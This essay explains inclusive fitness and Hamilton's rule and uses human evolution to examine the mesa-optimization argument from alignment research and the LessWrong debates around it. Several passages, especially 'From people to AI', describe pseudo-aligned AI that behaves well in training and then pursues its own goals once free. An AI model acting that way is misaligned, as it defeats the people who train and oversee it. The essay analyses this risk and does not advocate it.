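# Inclusive genetic fitness and the goals humans acquired instead

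## Inclusive fitness, outer objectives and inner goals

Inclusive genetic fitness (IGF) measures how well an organism's traits spread copies of its genes, through its own offspring and through its effects on relatives. Natural selection favors traits that do well by this measure, and the human brain is one of the results. Yet people seldom set out to spread their genes. They want to stay alive, gain status, experience new things and see their children thrive, and some decide not to have children. Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to get AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend, often cite this mismatch as a precedent for a process that selects for one thing and produces agents who pursue others. Some of their colleagues think this description is wrong, or that it is right but teaches little about AI. The dispute draws on evolutionary biology, the theory of learning and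 terms that alignment researchers coined.

### Hamilton's rule

Counting offspring, the obvious way to measure evolutionary success, accounts for parental care but not for help to a brother or a cousin. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, observed that a full sibling is as close a relative as a child, since each has a one-half chance of carrying a copy of a given gene by common descent. A gene that makes its bearer help siblings can therefore spread even if the bearer has fewer offspring as a result, provided the help gives the siblings enough additional offspring.

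Hamilton's measure starts with the number of offspring an individual raises, subtracts any due to others' help, and adds back any lost to others' harm. It then adds the individual's own effects on other people's reproduction, each multiplied by relatedness, which is one half for a full sibling, a quarter for a half-sibling, and an eighth for a first cousin. The definition in *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* has the same two parts, but limits the second to effects for which the organism is causally responsible, so a woman's inclusive fitness doesn't include nieces who would have been born without her.

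Hamilton's rule follows from this accounting. In the form that *The inclusive fitness controversy* gives it, a trait spreads by natural selection if and only if rb − c > 0, or equivalently

rb > c

where c is the cost to the individual, b is the benefit to the relative and r is their relatedness.

Suppose a person gives up one child of their own, and this lets a full sibling raise three extra children. The cost is 1, the benefit is 3 and relatedness is 0.5. Since 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, selection would favour a trait that led to such sacrifices. This calculation counts one's own child as 1, although the child carries only half of one's genes. Counting gene copies directly gives the same result. A child carries half and a niece or nephew a quarter, so the sacrifice loses 0.5 and gains 0.75. If the sibling raised only two extra children, the gain would equal the loss. If a first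 cousin raised the extra three, selection would not favour the sacrifice, because 0.125 × 3 = 0.375, which is less than 1.

Hamilton illustrated the point with a model world in which genes strictly determine behaviour. Nobody there would die to save any single person, but everybody would die to save more than two brothers, four half-brothers or eight first cousins. The rule describes the average effect of a trait across a population, so individuals don't have to do this calculation themselves.

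### Why a behaviour exists and how it works

Hamilton carefully described how organisms appear to behave, without committing to any claim about what goes on inside them. A species that fits the model evolves so that each organism "appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness". In the companion paper, *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II* (1964), Hamilton wrote that individuals will "seem to value" their neighbours' fitness according to relatedness.

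Biologists distinguish ultimate explanations, which concern why a behaviour exists, from proximate explanations, which concern how it works (Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West, 2011, *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*). An ultimate explanation cites the effects on fitness that led selection to favour a trait, while a proximate one cites the mechanisms that produce it, such as hormones, senses, learning and feelings.

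Herring gulls are a good example, which Hamilton took from the ethologist Niko Tinbergen. For two or three days after their eggs hatch, gulls accept strange chicks that an experimenter puts among their own. By the end of the first week they drive strangers away. Hamilton suggested an ultimate explanation: chicks become mobile at about this age, so a parent that could not tell them apart would start to waste food on unrelated young. The proximate explanation is that gulls learn to recognise their own chicks, and until then feed whatever chick is in the nest. Two tropical terns also fit this explanation. Noddies nest in trees, where chicks stay put, and never learn to recognise their young, while sooty terns nest on the ground and learn to do so within four days.

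A gull doesn't need to know or care about genes for this to work. Fitness is the ultimate explanation, because it accounts for why the mechanism exists. The proximate explanation is that the mechanism responds to a place and a familiar chick. The two can both be true, but concluding from the ultimate explanation that the gull *wants* to spread its genes ignores the proximate one. The same mistake is easier to make about people, because they do have wants and can report some of them.

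### Base objectives and mesa-objectives

Alignment researchers describe a similar gap in other terms, most of which come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). In machine learning, programmers run a training procedure that searches for model parameters that score well on some measure, rather than writing the parameters by hand. The paper defines an *optimizer* as any system that searches through possibilities for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. The training procedure is the **base optimizer** and its measure is the **base objective**.

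The trained model may just be a collection of well-tuned rules, but training might also produce a model that is itself an optimizer, one that searches among options such as plans for those that do best by some standard of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model a **mesa-optimizer** (they give *mesa* as the Greek for "below", the opposite of *meta*) and its standard the **mesa-objective**. "Outer objective" and "inner goal" are plainer names for the base objective and the mesa-objective.

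Behaviour alone does not reveal whether something is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched for a design that would do so, but the cap itself runs no search. Hubinger and colleagues therefore use a separate term, the *behavioral objective*, for whatever a system's behaviour appears to optimize. The organisms in Hamilton's model have inclusive fitness as their behavioral objective, regardless of what goals, if any, they have internally.

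A toy example shows how the mesa-objective can differ from the base objective. An agent learning to navigate mazes is rewarded for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn identical scores, so training cannot favour one goal over the other. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate expertly to a red object instead of a door. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer *pseudo-aligned* if its objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not robustly beyond it.

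"Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrates the gap between outer objectives and inner goals with an example from biology. "To a first approximation", evolution selects organisms by their inclusive genetic fitness in some environment, so natural selection is the base optimizer and fitness is the base objective. Most organisms are not mesa-optimizers. A plant, on this account, is not trying to achieve anything and merely carries out heuristics that selection settled in advance. Human brains run goal-directed searches of their own, which lets people do things entirely new to evolution, such as building computers. Since people tend not to care how common their alleles (gene variants) are in the population, the new things they do can serve their own goals while scoring very badly on fitness. Deciding not to have children is a possible example.

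Why should selection produce searching brains in some lineages and fixed rules in others? Hubinger and colleagues sketch an answer with a small formula. Let an environment contain N situations, each of which needs its own response, and let P be the total optimization the base optimizer can supply. Building an organism that can do an amount x of optimizing for itself uses up f(x) of that total. The base optimizer has to spread the remainder over all N situations, while the organism can bring its whole x to each one. Each situation therefore receives

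(P − f(x)) / N + x

As an invented example, suppose P is 1,000, building a brain uses 200 of it, and the brain then contributes 20 in every situation. With 10 situations, organisms with and without brains do equally well, at 100 per situation. With 100 situations, the organism without a brain gets 10 per situation and the one with a brain gets 28. The more varied the world, the greater the advantage of having the organism do the searching itself. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable assumptions, and it covers only whether an organism will search, not what it will search for.

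A footnote in "Risks from Learned Optimization" concedes that real evolution is more complicated and that the analogy probably would not survive "intense scrutiny". The paper presents it as evocative and, to some extent, as an existence proof. One case can show that a selection process can produce agents whose goals differ from what it selects for, but not how often this happens. The paper also distinguishes the *inner alignment problem*, the gap between base objective and mesa-objective, from the *outer alignment problem*, the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intended. Natural selection has no programmer, so only the inner gap has a counterpart in the human case.

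### Selection, reward and wants

Applying the scheme to people raises another difficulty. Hubinger and colleagues refer to "the objective function stored in the human brain" as if it were clear which part of the brain's workings that is, but reinforcement learning (RL) theory offers at least two candidates.

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error, in which a signal called the reward strengthens whatever produced the rewarded behaviour. The learner isn't told which action was right. Because rewards often arrive late, many reinforcement learning systems also learn to estimate how much reward they can expect from each situation onwards. These estimates are called learned values. After each step, the learner moves its estimate for the situation it just left towards the reward it received plus its slightly discounted estimate for the situation it is now in. Over many repetitions,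 value spreads backwards from the reward to the things that lead to it. For example, a thirsty child who has found a tap will head for it. Seeing the tap doesn't quench the child's thirst, but the sight has acquired value, and that value steers the child's choice before any water arrives.

Animals' brains generate their own reward signals. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) therefore regard textbook diagrams of reinforcement learning, which show reward coming from the environment, as seriously misleading for animals. They argue that evolution hard-wired the primary rewards because of their relevance to reproductive success, and they used simulations to investigate which reward function would best serve fitness.

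Singh and colleagues placed agents in a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners differed between worlds but stayed fixed for an agent's lifetime of 75,000 steps. An agent's fitness went up by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, let agents learn under each, and compared the resulting fitness.

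Rewarding the agent only for what counted as fitness, the obvious choice, did not produce the highest fitness. Every reward function that outperformed the best fitness-only function also penalised thirst. The penalty had to be about the right size. The best function gave a reward of −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty. Under some other functions, agents were thirsty far less often but ate too little.

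In a second experiment, food appeared inside boxes, and in one version none appeared during the first half of an agent's life. The best reward function for that version made opening boxes rewarding in itself. Agents with this reward function opened empty boxes for 10,000 steps, then fed at a nearly constant rate as soon as food appeared, while agents with fitness-based rewards still had to learn to open boxes for food.

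These worlds are tiny, and the researchers wrote the fitness function themselves and searched the list of rewards exhaustively, which natural selection does not do. A later simulation, *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), has no central scoring. Its agents inherit reward functions from their parents with mutations, learn during their lives, and reproduce or die of age or hunger. Such models are useful here because they separate what selection favours, what the reward function responds to, and what an agent learns to pursue, which discussions of human nature often conflate. In the grid world, selection favoured eating, the reward function responded to thirst as well as hunger, and a given agent learned to head for one particular corner. No inherited reward function could have specified that corner, because the water was somewhere else in other worlds.

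The same separation applies to a person with a sweet tooth. Selection favoured getting enough energy, but the reward system responds to sweetness, even in a drink with no calories. The person may want a certain cake from a certain shop, or may want to give up sugar altogether, which conflicts with the reward. Wanting a thing also differs from wanting the reward that comes with it. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* uses the term "reward optimizer" only for an agent that would reliably choose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. Someone who would make the opposite choice wants the pizza itself. The wants of the agents in the grid consist entirely of learned values. Whether every human want likewise grows out of reward is in dispute. In a 2022 online exchange, one participant argued that the theory poorly explains people's desire for their children's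 success and their fear of death.

There are three main views of the human case. One, close to the illustration in Hubinger and colleagues, is that selection for fitness produced people who want other things, and that training could do the same to AI. Another is that people act as if they maximise a proxy bundle, a weighted set of things that correlated with fitness in ancestral conditions. The third is that fitness was never a target and people learn their values within a lifetime. Supporters of this third view can add that inclusive fitness is undefined to the extent that effects on fitness are not additive, as *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* notes. Supporters of the three views disagree about why selection would install proxies instead of fitness itself, whether people's choices about children still track fitness, where the fear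 of death comes from, how parents come to love adopted children, and how much any of this can show about training AI.

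## The view that selection for fitness produced people who want other things

People who hold the first view point out that little of ordinary life looks like an effort to reproduce. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in an essay for *Discover*, calls the theory that the brain maximises fitness "obviously, crashingly, stunningly wrong". People use contraception, adopt unrelated children, take vows of celibacy and go without food to buy heroin. Pinker also warns against replying that spreading genes is still everyone's deepest and best-hidden motive, because that confuses the reason a want evolved with what the person wants.

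### Adaptation-executers

Pinker credits this way of thinking to the anthropologists Donald Symons and John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides. Tooby and Cosmides gave it a name when they wrote that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers", a sentence quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*. An adaptation is a mechanism that selection built because it solved a recurring problem for an organism's ancestors. To execute it is to run it, whether or not it still solves the problem.

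*The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) criticises evolutionists who tried to explain behaviour by showing how it raised fitness in present circumstances. Tooby and Cosmides think researchers are tempted to treat the "goal" of evolution as the organism's own goal because selection and some of the brain's goal-seeking mechanisms are both feedback processes. But a person receives a full set of genes at conception, before meeting present circumstances, so those circumstances can't explain the design of the mechanisms. When behaviour does raise fitness now, it is because the present resembles the past in the ways that matter to the mechanism. The relevant past is a weighted average of the conditions that shaped a particular mechanism, so it may differ between, say, eyes and language.

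Tooby and Cosmides's main example comes from Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children grew up together in small groups from infancy and later showed no sexual interest in one another. They attribute this to a mechanism that treats close contact in the first years of life as a sign of kinship and dampens attraction. Among foragers, children who grew up together were often relatives, so the mechanism would have reduced inbreeding, which produced less healthy offspring. On the kibbutz, the same mechanism ruled out suitable partners. A researcher who assumed that the avoidance must serve fitness could always think of a benefit, for example that strangers are easier to deceive and so make more manageable mates. Their explanation doesn't require a present benefit, but it does depend on the mechanism existing, which they treat as likely rather than proven.

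### What family size can and can't reveal

If they are right, researchers can't find out what a trait is for by checking whether people who have it have more children. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, Symons (1990) gives seven reasons for this. Suppose fever helps the body fight infection. The people with the highest fevers are often the sickest, so they may well have fewer children than people who never caught anything. Nobody learns what the lens of the eye is for by comparing how many children people with good and bad lenses have. A trait may go along with large families because something else causes both, or because it has an effect now that it didn't have when it evolved. An advantage too small for any survey to detect can still make a trait spread over many generations.

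Symons also discusses smoking among the Efe, who forage in the Ituri Forest of central Africa. About half the men and a third of the women smoked tobacco or cannabis, which had reached them only recently. An anthropologist knew Efe who walked four and a half hours to a village, worked for two hours and walked back the same day for a supply that would last twelve hours. Men who smoked had fewer possessions, and men with fewer possessions were less likely to obtain wives. Researchers who expect behaviour to serve fitness have to look for a hidden benefit of smoking. Symons sees no need to look for one, since the theory gives no reason to expect smoking to be adaptive, and would rather study what the drugs reveal about the brain.

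Symons denies that the mind contains a general instruction to reproduce, which misfires in new surroundings. He compares such an instruction to a chess program whose only rule is "win". He adds that people in industrial societies knowingly have far fewer children than they could. They can see that some couples much like themselves have very large families, but few of them do the same.

If family size is weak evidence of what selection designed a trait to do, small families can't prove on their own that nobody has fitness as a goal, because a mind could have the goal and pursue it badly. The chess comparison is also weaker than it looks. A chess program needs more than the rule "win", but good programs still have the aim of winning and combine it with search and a lot of knowledge. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), the AI alignment writer Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that a mind that cares only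 about fitness is possible in principle. He says it would have sex only to reproduce, and would eat because it had worked out that reproduction requires food. After menopause it would look after grandchildren until illness made it a net drain on the family, and then kill itself. Humans, he writes, ended up with "a thousand shards of desire" instead.

### The taste bud argument

Yudkowsky's essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) makes the case using taste buds. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce and valuable, and taste buds steered people towards them. In rich countries, calories are now so plentiful that they do harm, and bread lacks micronutrients that leaves and nuts used to supply, but taste buds have stayed the same. LessWrong Wiki points out that if taste buds maximised fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin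 to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

To explain why this doesn't happen, Yudkowsky compares taste buds to a Phillips screwdriver, which doesn't reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw. The designer meant it to turn screws, but that intention existed only in the designer's mind. The blade may slip and cut the user's hand, or a child may use the screwdriver as a chisel. Yudkowsky therefore distinguishes the screwdriver's cause, its shape, its consequences and what it means to the people who use it, and says that only the shape is in the screwdriver itself.

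Taste buds for sugar exist because a long line of ancestors liked sugar, ate apples and had children, until everyone carried the gene variant responsible. A taste bud is a molecular sensor connected to reinforcement circuitry, so it makes its owner want more of whatever they just ate but doesn't itself obtain food. Today it may lead to a craving for chocolate, followed by weight gain, fewer dates and fewer children, which is the reverse of the pattern that produced it. What it means to Yudkowsky is that he likes chocolate, wishes it were less harmful, and would be happy to see either the chocolate or the person eating it redesigned.

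Yudkowsky thinks it is not quite right to say that people today do whatever would have spread their genes in a hunter-gatherer society, since nobody choosing a dessert asks which one would have done that, and hunter-gatherers had no chocolate.

The essay overstates its case when it claims that nobody who deliberately maximised fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving, since one cookie barely affects anyone's chances of having children. Yudkowsky also gives no data to show that eating chocolate leads to smaller families. Neither point matters much, because the argument only requires that the liking for sugar persists when its effect on fitness changes.

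### Offers that a fitness maximiser would accept

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment organisation, kept meeting people who disputed all this. Posting as So8res (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares suggested that the dispute ran together several claims:

- People do not literally optimise for IGF, and regularly trade it off against other things they value.
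- If an AI's objectives included goodness in the way that human values include IGF, the future would not be particularly good.
- Niceness is not "canonical": AIs will not by default give humanity a significant share of the universe in a spirit of cooperation.

Soares hopes that the first is uncontroversial, and supports it with a series of imaginary offers. Suppose a surgeon offers to replace a person's enjoyment of art and beautiful scenery with a reasoning module that is better at serving the same fitness purposes, such as finding safe places with plenty of food. If a lack of interest in art would put off potential mates, the surgeon will also make the patient attractive enough to compensate. A fitness maximiser would accept. Soares would not, and he asks readers who would also refuse whether their decision is really based on how many descendants they would have, or just on attachment to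 what they would lose.

Another test concerns parents whose children are about to move from biological bodies to silicon, leaving their genomes behind. A fitness maximiser would protest that this destroyed almost everything of value, but Soares expects most parents to go on loving their children. Finally, a fitness maximiser would consider it about the best offer imaginable to die immediately so that something else could use its atoms to spread its genes as effectively as possible.

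Not everyone gave the expected answers. The commenter PashaKamyshev would consider giving up the enjoyment of visual things for ten more children, and did care that children have genomes. But the ten had to be with PashaKamyshev's current wife, and a fitness maximiser would care about a wife only as a means. The alignment researcher Alex Turner objected to the silicon test on more theoretical grounds. The ancestral record fits selection for copies of a family's "information patterns" in any material as well as it fits selection for copies of genomes, because the two had always occurred together. The same ambiguity arose with the maze agent that learned to reach red doors. Parents who accept silicon children may therefore fail the outer objective on only one reading of it.

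Ben Pace, another commenter, proposed a test of whether people maximise fitness. A woman who had a child every nine months throughout her fertile years would have about 50. But she has hundreds of thousands of eggs, and doctors can now remove and store them. A fitness maximiser would get other women to carry her children, by paying them or finding women who were infertile. Pace guesses that many women could have 50 to 100 children this way and a few could have tens of thousands. In a world of fitness maximisers, poor women might spend more than half their lives pregnant for pay, and the population might be 10 to 1,000 times larger. These figures are speculative, but no society is close to this. Donating sperm is even easier, and fitness maximisers would pay sperm banks to take theirs, but in reality the banks pay the donors.

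### Tekofsky's objection

Shoshannah Tekofsky replied to Soares that some people do optimise for IGF. Tekofsky knew several, mostly women, who made every major life decision with the number and quality of their children in mind. Tekofsky argued that such people are a minority only because the environment has changed too fast. Because of birth control, sex drive no longer reliably leads to children. Tekofsky expected that in a few generations, everyone alive would be descended from people who wanted children regardless of their sex drive.

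Tekofsky then wrote a longer rebuttal, now titled *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers*. Because brain surgery is frightening and people would reasonably distrust anyone who proposed it, Tekofsky imagined offering pills instead, including one that makes healthy food delicious and unhealthy food horrible. In another version, a genie has found someone the perfect mate, but the mate will die in convulsions if ever exposed to fine art. Tekofsky expected that most single people would still want to meet this mate.

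They might, but wanting a perfect partner more than art isn't the same as wanting descendants. The food pill has the same problem. One commenter would gladly take it to lose weight, feel better and live longer, and hadn't thought about having more children.

Other replies asked what real devotion to fitness would involve. Rob Bensinger wondered whether having many poor children might produce more descendants than having a few happy ones. If so, parents who maximised IGF would be strongly tempted to do it, and revulsion would be an odd reaction. Tekofsky cited a fertility doctor who had secretly used his own sperm on patients, a case that Pinker also lists among the rare exceptions. The writer Gwern answered that even such doctors fell far short of maximising their fitness. As far as Gwern knew, none had bribed colleagues to use his sperm, or spent a few million dollars of savings on a dozen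 surrogate pregnancies. Gwern thought incompetence was an unlikely explanation, since they only had to pay.

Tekofsky also described a disorienting change during a first pregnancy, a sense of having become part of an "intergenerational organism" whose survival mattered more than Tekofsky's own. Although this resembles caring about fitness, it looks more like an adaptation for mothering because the feeling began with pregnancy. Someone who cared about fitness as such would already have felt the same way about other relatives, only less strongly. By Hamilton's accounting, a first cousin's child counts for an eighth as much as one's own, and pregnancy doesn't change that.

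Tekofsky's prediction about future generations has a different problem. If people who want many children come to predominate, it will be because selection favoured them. That would show the outer objective acting on a population, but the people themselves might simply love children.

One participant imagined a man of average intelligence who cares only about reproducing and has casual sex every night. When he learns that sperm donation would produce more babies, he gives up sex at once. He reasons poorly, but he is still a fitness maximiser because he is trying to maximise his fitness. Very few people would do what he does, even among those who organise their lives around their families.

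Tekofsky eventually withdrew the claim and explained why in a note on the post. Tekofsky had used "optimizer" in its everyday sense, in which a student who studies constantly but spends one evening a week with a partner is still optimising for grades. In the strict sense, the student is not an optimizer because of that evening. Nobody in the exchange denied that some people put children at the centre of their lives, and Tekofsky's observations about them still stand.

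### Do people's answers reveal their goals?

Martin Randall objected to most of these tests. In today's culture, someone who announced that they would give up all enjoyment of beauty to have more descendants would probably put off potential partners and friends. A real fitness maximiser would therefore say no to the surgeon, like everybody else. Randall argued that asking any intelligence what it would do in hypothetical situations can't reveal what it is optimising for.

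Alex Flint replied that people can still ask themselves the questions in private. Randall thought this helped only a little. People are imperfect liars, so a mind built to maximise fitness might do better if it sincerely believed it had other goals. Before this exchange, Symons had noted that researchers who saw people as fitness maximisers strongly denied that people strive for fitness consciously, arguing that they do it better when unaware of it.

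Randall is right that a "no" to the surgeon is weak evidence. But such answers don't support the hidden-goal hypothesis either, because its rival predicts the same ones. A hidden goal should still show up in what people do when an opportunity is cheap, legal and private. Gwern's point about the unwritten cheques and Pace's about the unused eggs are therefore stronger evidence than anything people say about art.

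### From people to AI

One objection to Soares's second claim is that people do care about their children, which seems fairly close to caring about fitness, so perhaps an AI that came equally close to caring about goodness would be good enough. Soares answers that "optima often occur at extremes", and that concepts which agree in ordinary cases tend to differ widely there. On the savanna, loving one's children and spreading one's genes called for much the same behaviour. Once children can move to silicon, the best possible outcome for a loving parent may contain no genes at all. Similarly, an AI might act well during training and then, once it was free to optimise in earnest, pursue something that people would find worthless. Soares imagines such AIs inventing "goodness-condoms", which let them get what they want without producing anything people would value.

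Turner thought that this argument proved too much. Suppose an exact copy of Turner also valued coffee enough to spend $40 a month on it. The two seem unlikely to become badly misaligned as soon as either started to optimise hard, since the copy would spend a little on coffee and otherwise want what Turner wants. This suggests that small differences in values can stay small. Soares's argument works better when the agent has acquired a substitute for the intended goal, such as love in place of gene-spreading, than when it has the intended goal plus something extra. The post does not show which of these to expect from training. Quintin Pope objected to the comparison itself, arguing that ancestral humans had no concept of fitness that selection could have made them value.

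Some people expect a better outcome because they think an AI will be in a position similar to that of early humans. Its mind will be limited, so it will have to work through subgoals that may resemble human ones, and others will treat it according to how much they trust it. They think pressures like these made people nice, fair and honest, and might do the same for AI. Soares calls this wishful thinking that misunderstands where human niceness came from, but does not argue for that claim in the post.

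## The view that people act like maximisers of a bundle of proxies

Supporters of the second view think that, even if nobody pursues fitness, a fairly short list of proxies explains much of what people do. On this view, people act roughly as if they were maximising a bundle of proxies such as status and the success of their children. Yudkowsky's "thousand shards of desire" is a less specific account of what people pursue. A commenter stated the proxy view plainly in 2022, in a discussion of Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*.

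### Christiano's doubt and a reply to it

Turner had argued that training an agent with rewards need not produce an agent that wants reward. He pointed to evolution, where selection for inclusive fitness did not produce people who pursue it. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thought people were a poor test case. They did not look to him like pure RL agents with an innate reward function, so he thought their not chasing reward was little evidence about such agents. He also thought it would be surprising if people were pure RL agents, because selection favoured fit minds and there is no obvious reason why the fittest mind would use only RL. Christiano agreed that people don't effectively maximise inclusive fitness, but thought they had a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren, which further selection would strengthen.

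Steve Byrnes, who studies the brain as a guide to AI alignment, asked what "pure" meant. He would still call an agent that plans ahead an RL agent, even though its code includes a model that learns to predict what will happen next, a part that estimates values, and routines for moving information around. Byrnes thinks the brain works very roughly like this, but admits that this is a conjecture. One exception is the circuit that regulates heart rate, which the genome must specify in detail because nobody would survive learning it by trial and error.

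Christiano replied that the details of people's desire for their children's success, and of their fear of death, don't seem to match the theory that all human desires come from RL on an innate reward. He thought this theory made many bad predictions and had no real evidence behind it. A more limited theory, with RL as one ingredient among others, seemed more solid to him.

Another commenter used the same two examples to argue the opposite. On this commenter's model, selection for fitness produced mesa-optimizers whose inner goals include their children's success and not dying. These goals approximate fitness decently, and the commenter thought that maximising fitness directly would be intractable anyway. Human behaviour is then well approximated by that of an RL agent maximising

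children's success + not dying + status in the tribe + novelty + …

The commenter added that people sometimes build modified versions of these goals, as when they want an adopted child to succeed, and asked to hear more about the bad predictions. Someone else questioned the commenter's use of "inner learned reward" for what people maximise. They said Turner's point was that even a pure RL agent need not maximise its own reward, and suggested the commenter might have meant mesa-objectives.

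Christiano and the commenter were partly addressing different questions. Christiano's doubt concerns where desires come from, while the sum describes what people do. Someone whose genome wired in a fear of death directly would fit the sum just as well as someone who learned the fear through reward, so even a perfect fit would not resolve Christiano's doubt.

### What the formula commits its holder to

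With weights added, the claim is that people choose whatever gives the highest value of

U = Σ wᵢxᵢ

where each xᵢ is the amount of one proxy that a person expects from an option, and wᵢ is how much that proxy matters to them. The commenter wrote no weights, but the sum needs them, because there is no natural exchange rate between a year of life and a rise in status.

Each proxy on the list is supposed to have gone along with fitness in ancestral conditions and to be something people can sense or learn to recognise. Fitness itself is not on the list, so a proxy that stops raising fitness should keep its full weight, as sweetness does. The commenter's wording sometimes blurs the distinction between a proxy and the reason selection favoured it, as when the novelty term is described as being exposed to novelty *in order to* improve one's predictions. Better prediction may be why selection favoured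 curiosity, but a person who loves detective stories needn't care whether they predict anything better afterwards.

The weights imply that some amount of status makes up for a given risk of death, and that this amount stays the same from month to month unless the view includes a theory of how weights change. The plus signs imply that the proxies don't interact, so a trip abroad is worth as much to a mother whose child is ill as to one whose child is well. "Not dying" fits this assumption badly, because a person has to be alive to experience novelty.

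A plain sum also has no diminishing returns, so a sixteenth successful child adds as much as the first. The post *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* raises the possibility that human reward has a cap, and that having 16 direct descendants feels no better than having three. The bundle view can easily allow for this by replacing each x with a curve that flattens out, but then someone has to find the curve's shape.

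### A third child or a promotion

An invented example shows how maximising the bundle can differ from maximising fitness. A woman with two children can have a third or accept a promotion, but not both. She expects that a third child would leave less time and money for the other two, cutting the reproductive prospects of each by a tenth. The promotion would pay for better schools and raise their prospects by a twentieth each. If each child counts as 1, the third child adds 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 to her fitness and the promotion adds 0.1, so a fitness maximiser would have the child.

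Now suppose that she maximises a bundle of four proxies, with these weights and these expected changes:

| Proxy | Weight | Third child | Promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's success | 5 | +2 | +1 |
| Not dying | 10 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Status | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| Novelty | 1 | +1 | +2 |
| **Weighted total** | | **10** | **16** |

She takes the promotion because it offers a lot of status and still does some good for the children she has. The weights are consistent with her loving her children more than her job.

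But suppose she has the third child instead. Someone who holds this view can lower the weight on status from 3 to 0.5, and the child now wins by 10 to 8.5. Or they can keep the weights and use the "…" to add a dislike of longer hours that takes 7 points off the promotion. They could even add a term that scores 1 for whatever a person actually does and 0 for everything else. With enough weight on that term, the formula fits every possible life, so it predicts nothing.

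We can learn something about her weights from her choice if the list and the amounts are fixed. Taking the promotion shows that her weight on children's success is less than the sum of a tenth of her weight on not dying, three times her weight on status, and her weight on novelty. Many sets of weights satisfy that, so narrowing them down would take a long series of choices.

To make the claim testable, its proponents would have to fix the list of proxies before looking at the choices, and measure each proxy independently. For instance, they could ask her colleagues how much they respect her, instead of inferring the value of the status from how hard she worked for it. Then they could estimate the weights from one set of choices and use the same weights to predict another. Some patterns of choice would rule out every set of weights. If she preferred the promotion to the child, the child to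 a year abroad, and the year abroad to the promotion, with nothing else changing, no weighted sum could fit, because the promotion would need both a higher total than the child and a lower one.

### Fitting the past and predicting the new

Whether people are "well approximated" by the formula also depends on which behaviour it has to match. In ancestral conditions the proxies correlated with fitness, so someone maximising the bundle would mostly have acted like someone maximising fitness. Even a complete record of that behaviour might not show which they were maximising, just as behaviour in the mazes with red doors couldn't show whether the goal was doors or red things. Behaviour in new conditions is more informative because the two goals can lead to different actions there.

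Sperm donation, which Pace also mentioned, is one example. In a comment on *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment*, one reader calculated that a man who has only one or two children, when he could father hundreds by donating sperm for about the price of a monthly subway pass, gives up a fitness gain of more than 10,000%. By comparison, the gene variants that let adults digest milk, among the most strongly favoured known in human evolution, gave an advantage of about 5%. The bundle of proxies predicts this behaviour better than fitness maximisation does, since donating brings a man little status and no child to bring up.

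However, the proxy view does better only if "children's success" excludes genetic children a man will never meet. Otherwise, it predicts that men would queue to donate sperm. Wanting one's children to succeed also gives childless people no reason to have a first child, since they have no child yet whose success they could want. The list therefore needs a separate entry for having children, and proponents of the view have to define that entry before looking at what donors do.

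Behaviour with no obvious link to family or status is harder to explain this way. The same post mentions people who buy malaria nets for strangers, or who would make significant sacrifices to keep tigers from going extinct or Yosemite looking pretty. Perhaps they gain status by it, or perhaps the list of proxies needs terms for kindness and scenery. A story about ancestral fitness could support either explanation. Each term added to the list makes the claim fit people's behaviour better but also makes it less informative.

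Even if people's behaviour closely matched that of a maximiser, this would not show that the brain adds the proxies together. Suppose a man has drives to eat, to impress people and to look after his children, and he acts on whichever is strongest at the moment. Over a year, he might divide his time much as a maximiser would. But the two would differ when the terms of a trade changed. If offered a large sum of money to skip lunch, a maximiser would skip it, while the man might eat anyway if hunger were his strongest drive.

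In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a conflict of this kind between the part of the mind that makes long-term plans and instincts such as the urge to binge on Doritos. Which of them wins depends on some built-in rules and on how well each has earned reinforcement in the past. Alexander isn't sure how true this is. If it is roughly right, a person has at least two rankings of the same options, and a single utility function U describes the outcome of the conflict but not either ranking.

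### The biologists' version

Biologists who studied human behaviour held a version of this view decades earlier. Richard Alexander (1990), in *Epigenetic Rules and Darwinian Algorithms*, argued that selection gave people the ability to weigh costs and benefits by their direct or indirect effects on reproduction. People can do this by imagining outcomes, or by judging scenarios that others imagine, without knowing that it bears on reproduction. Their goals may be several steps away from having children. For example, status may go along with power, power with wealth, and wealth with the resources that reproduction requires. People may even vehemently deny that reproductive success is their goal.

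If status matters because it tends to bring power, and power because it tends to bring wealth, then the three form a chain, and a formula that adds a separate term for each may count the same benefit three times. And if the three always rise and fall together, researchers can't tell from people's choices how much weight each one has. They would need cases where one occurs without another, such as a revered monk who owns nothing or a rich recluse whom nobody respects.

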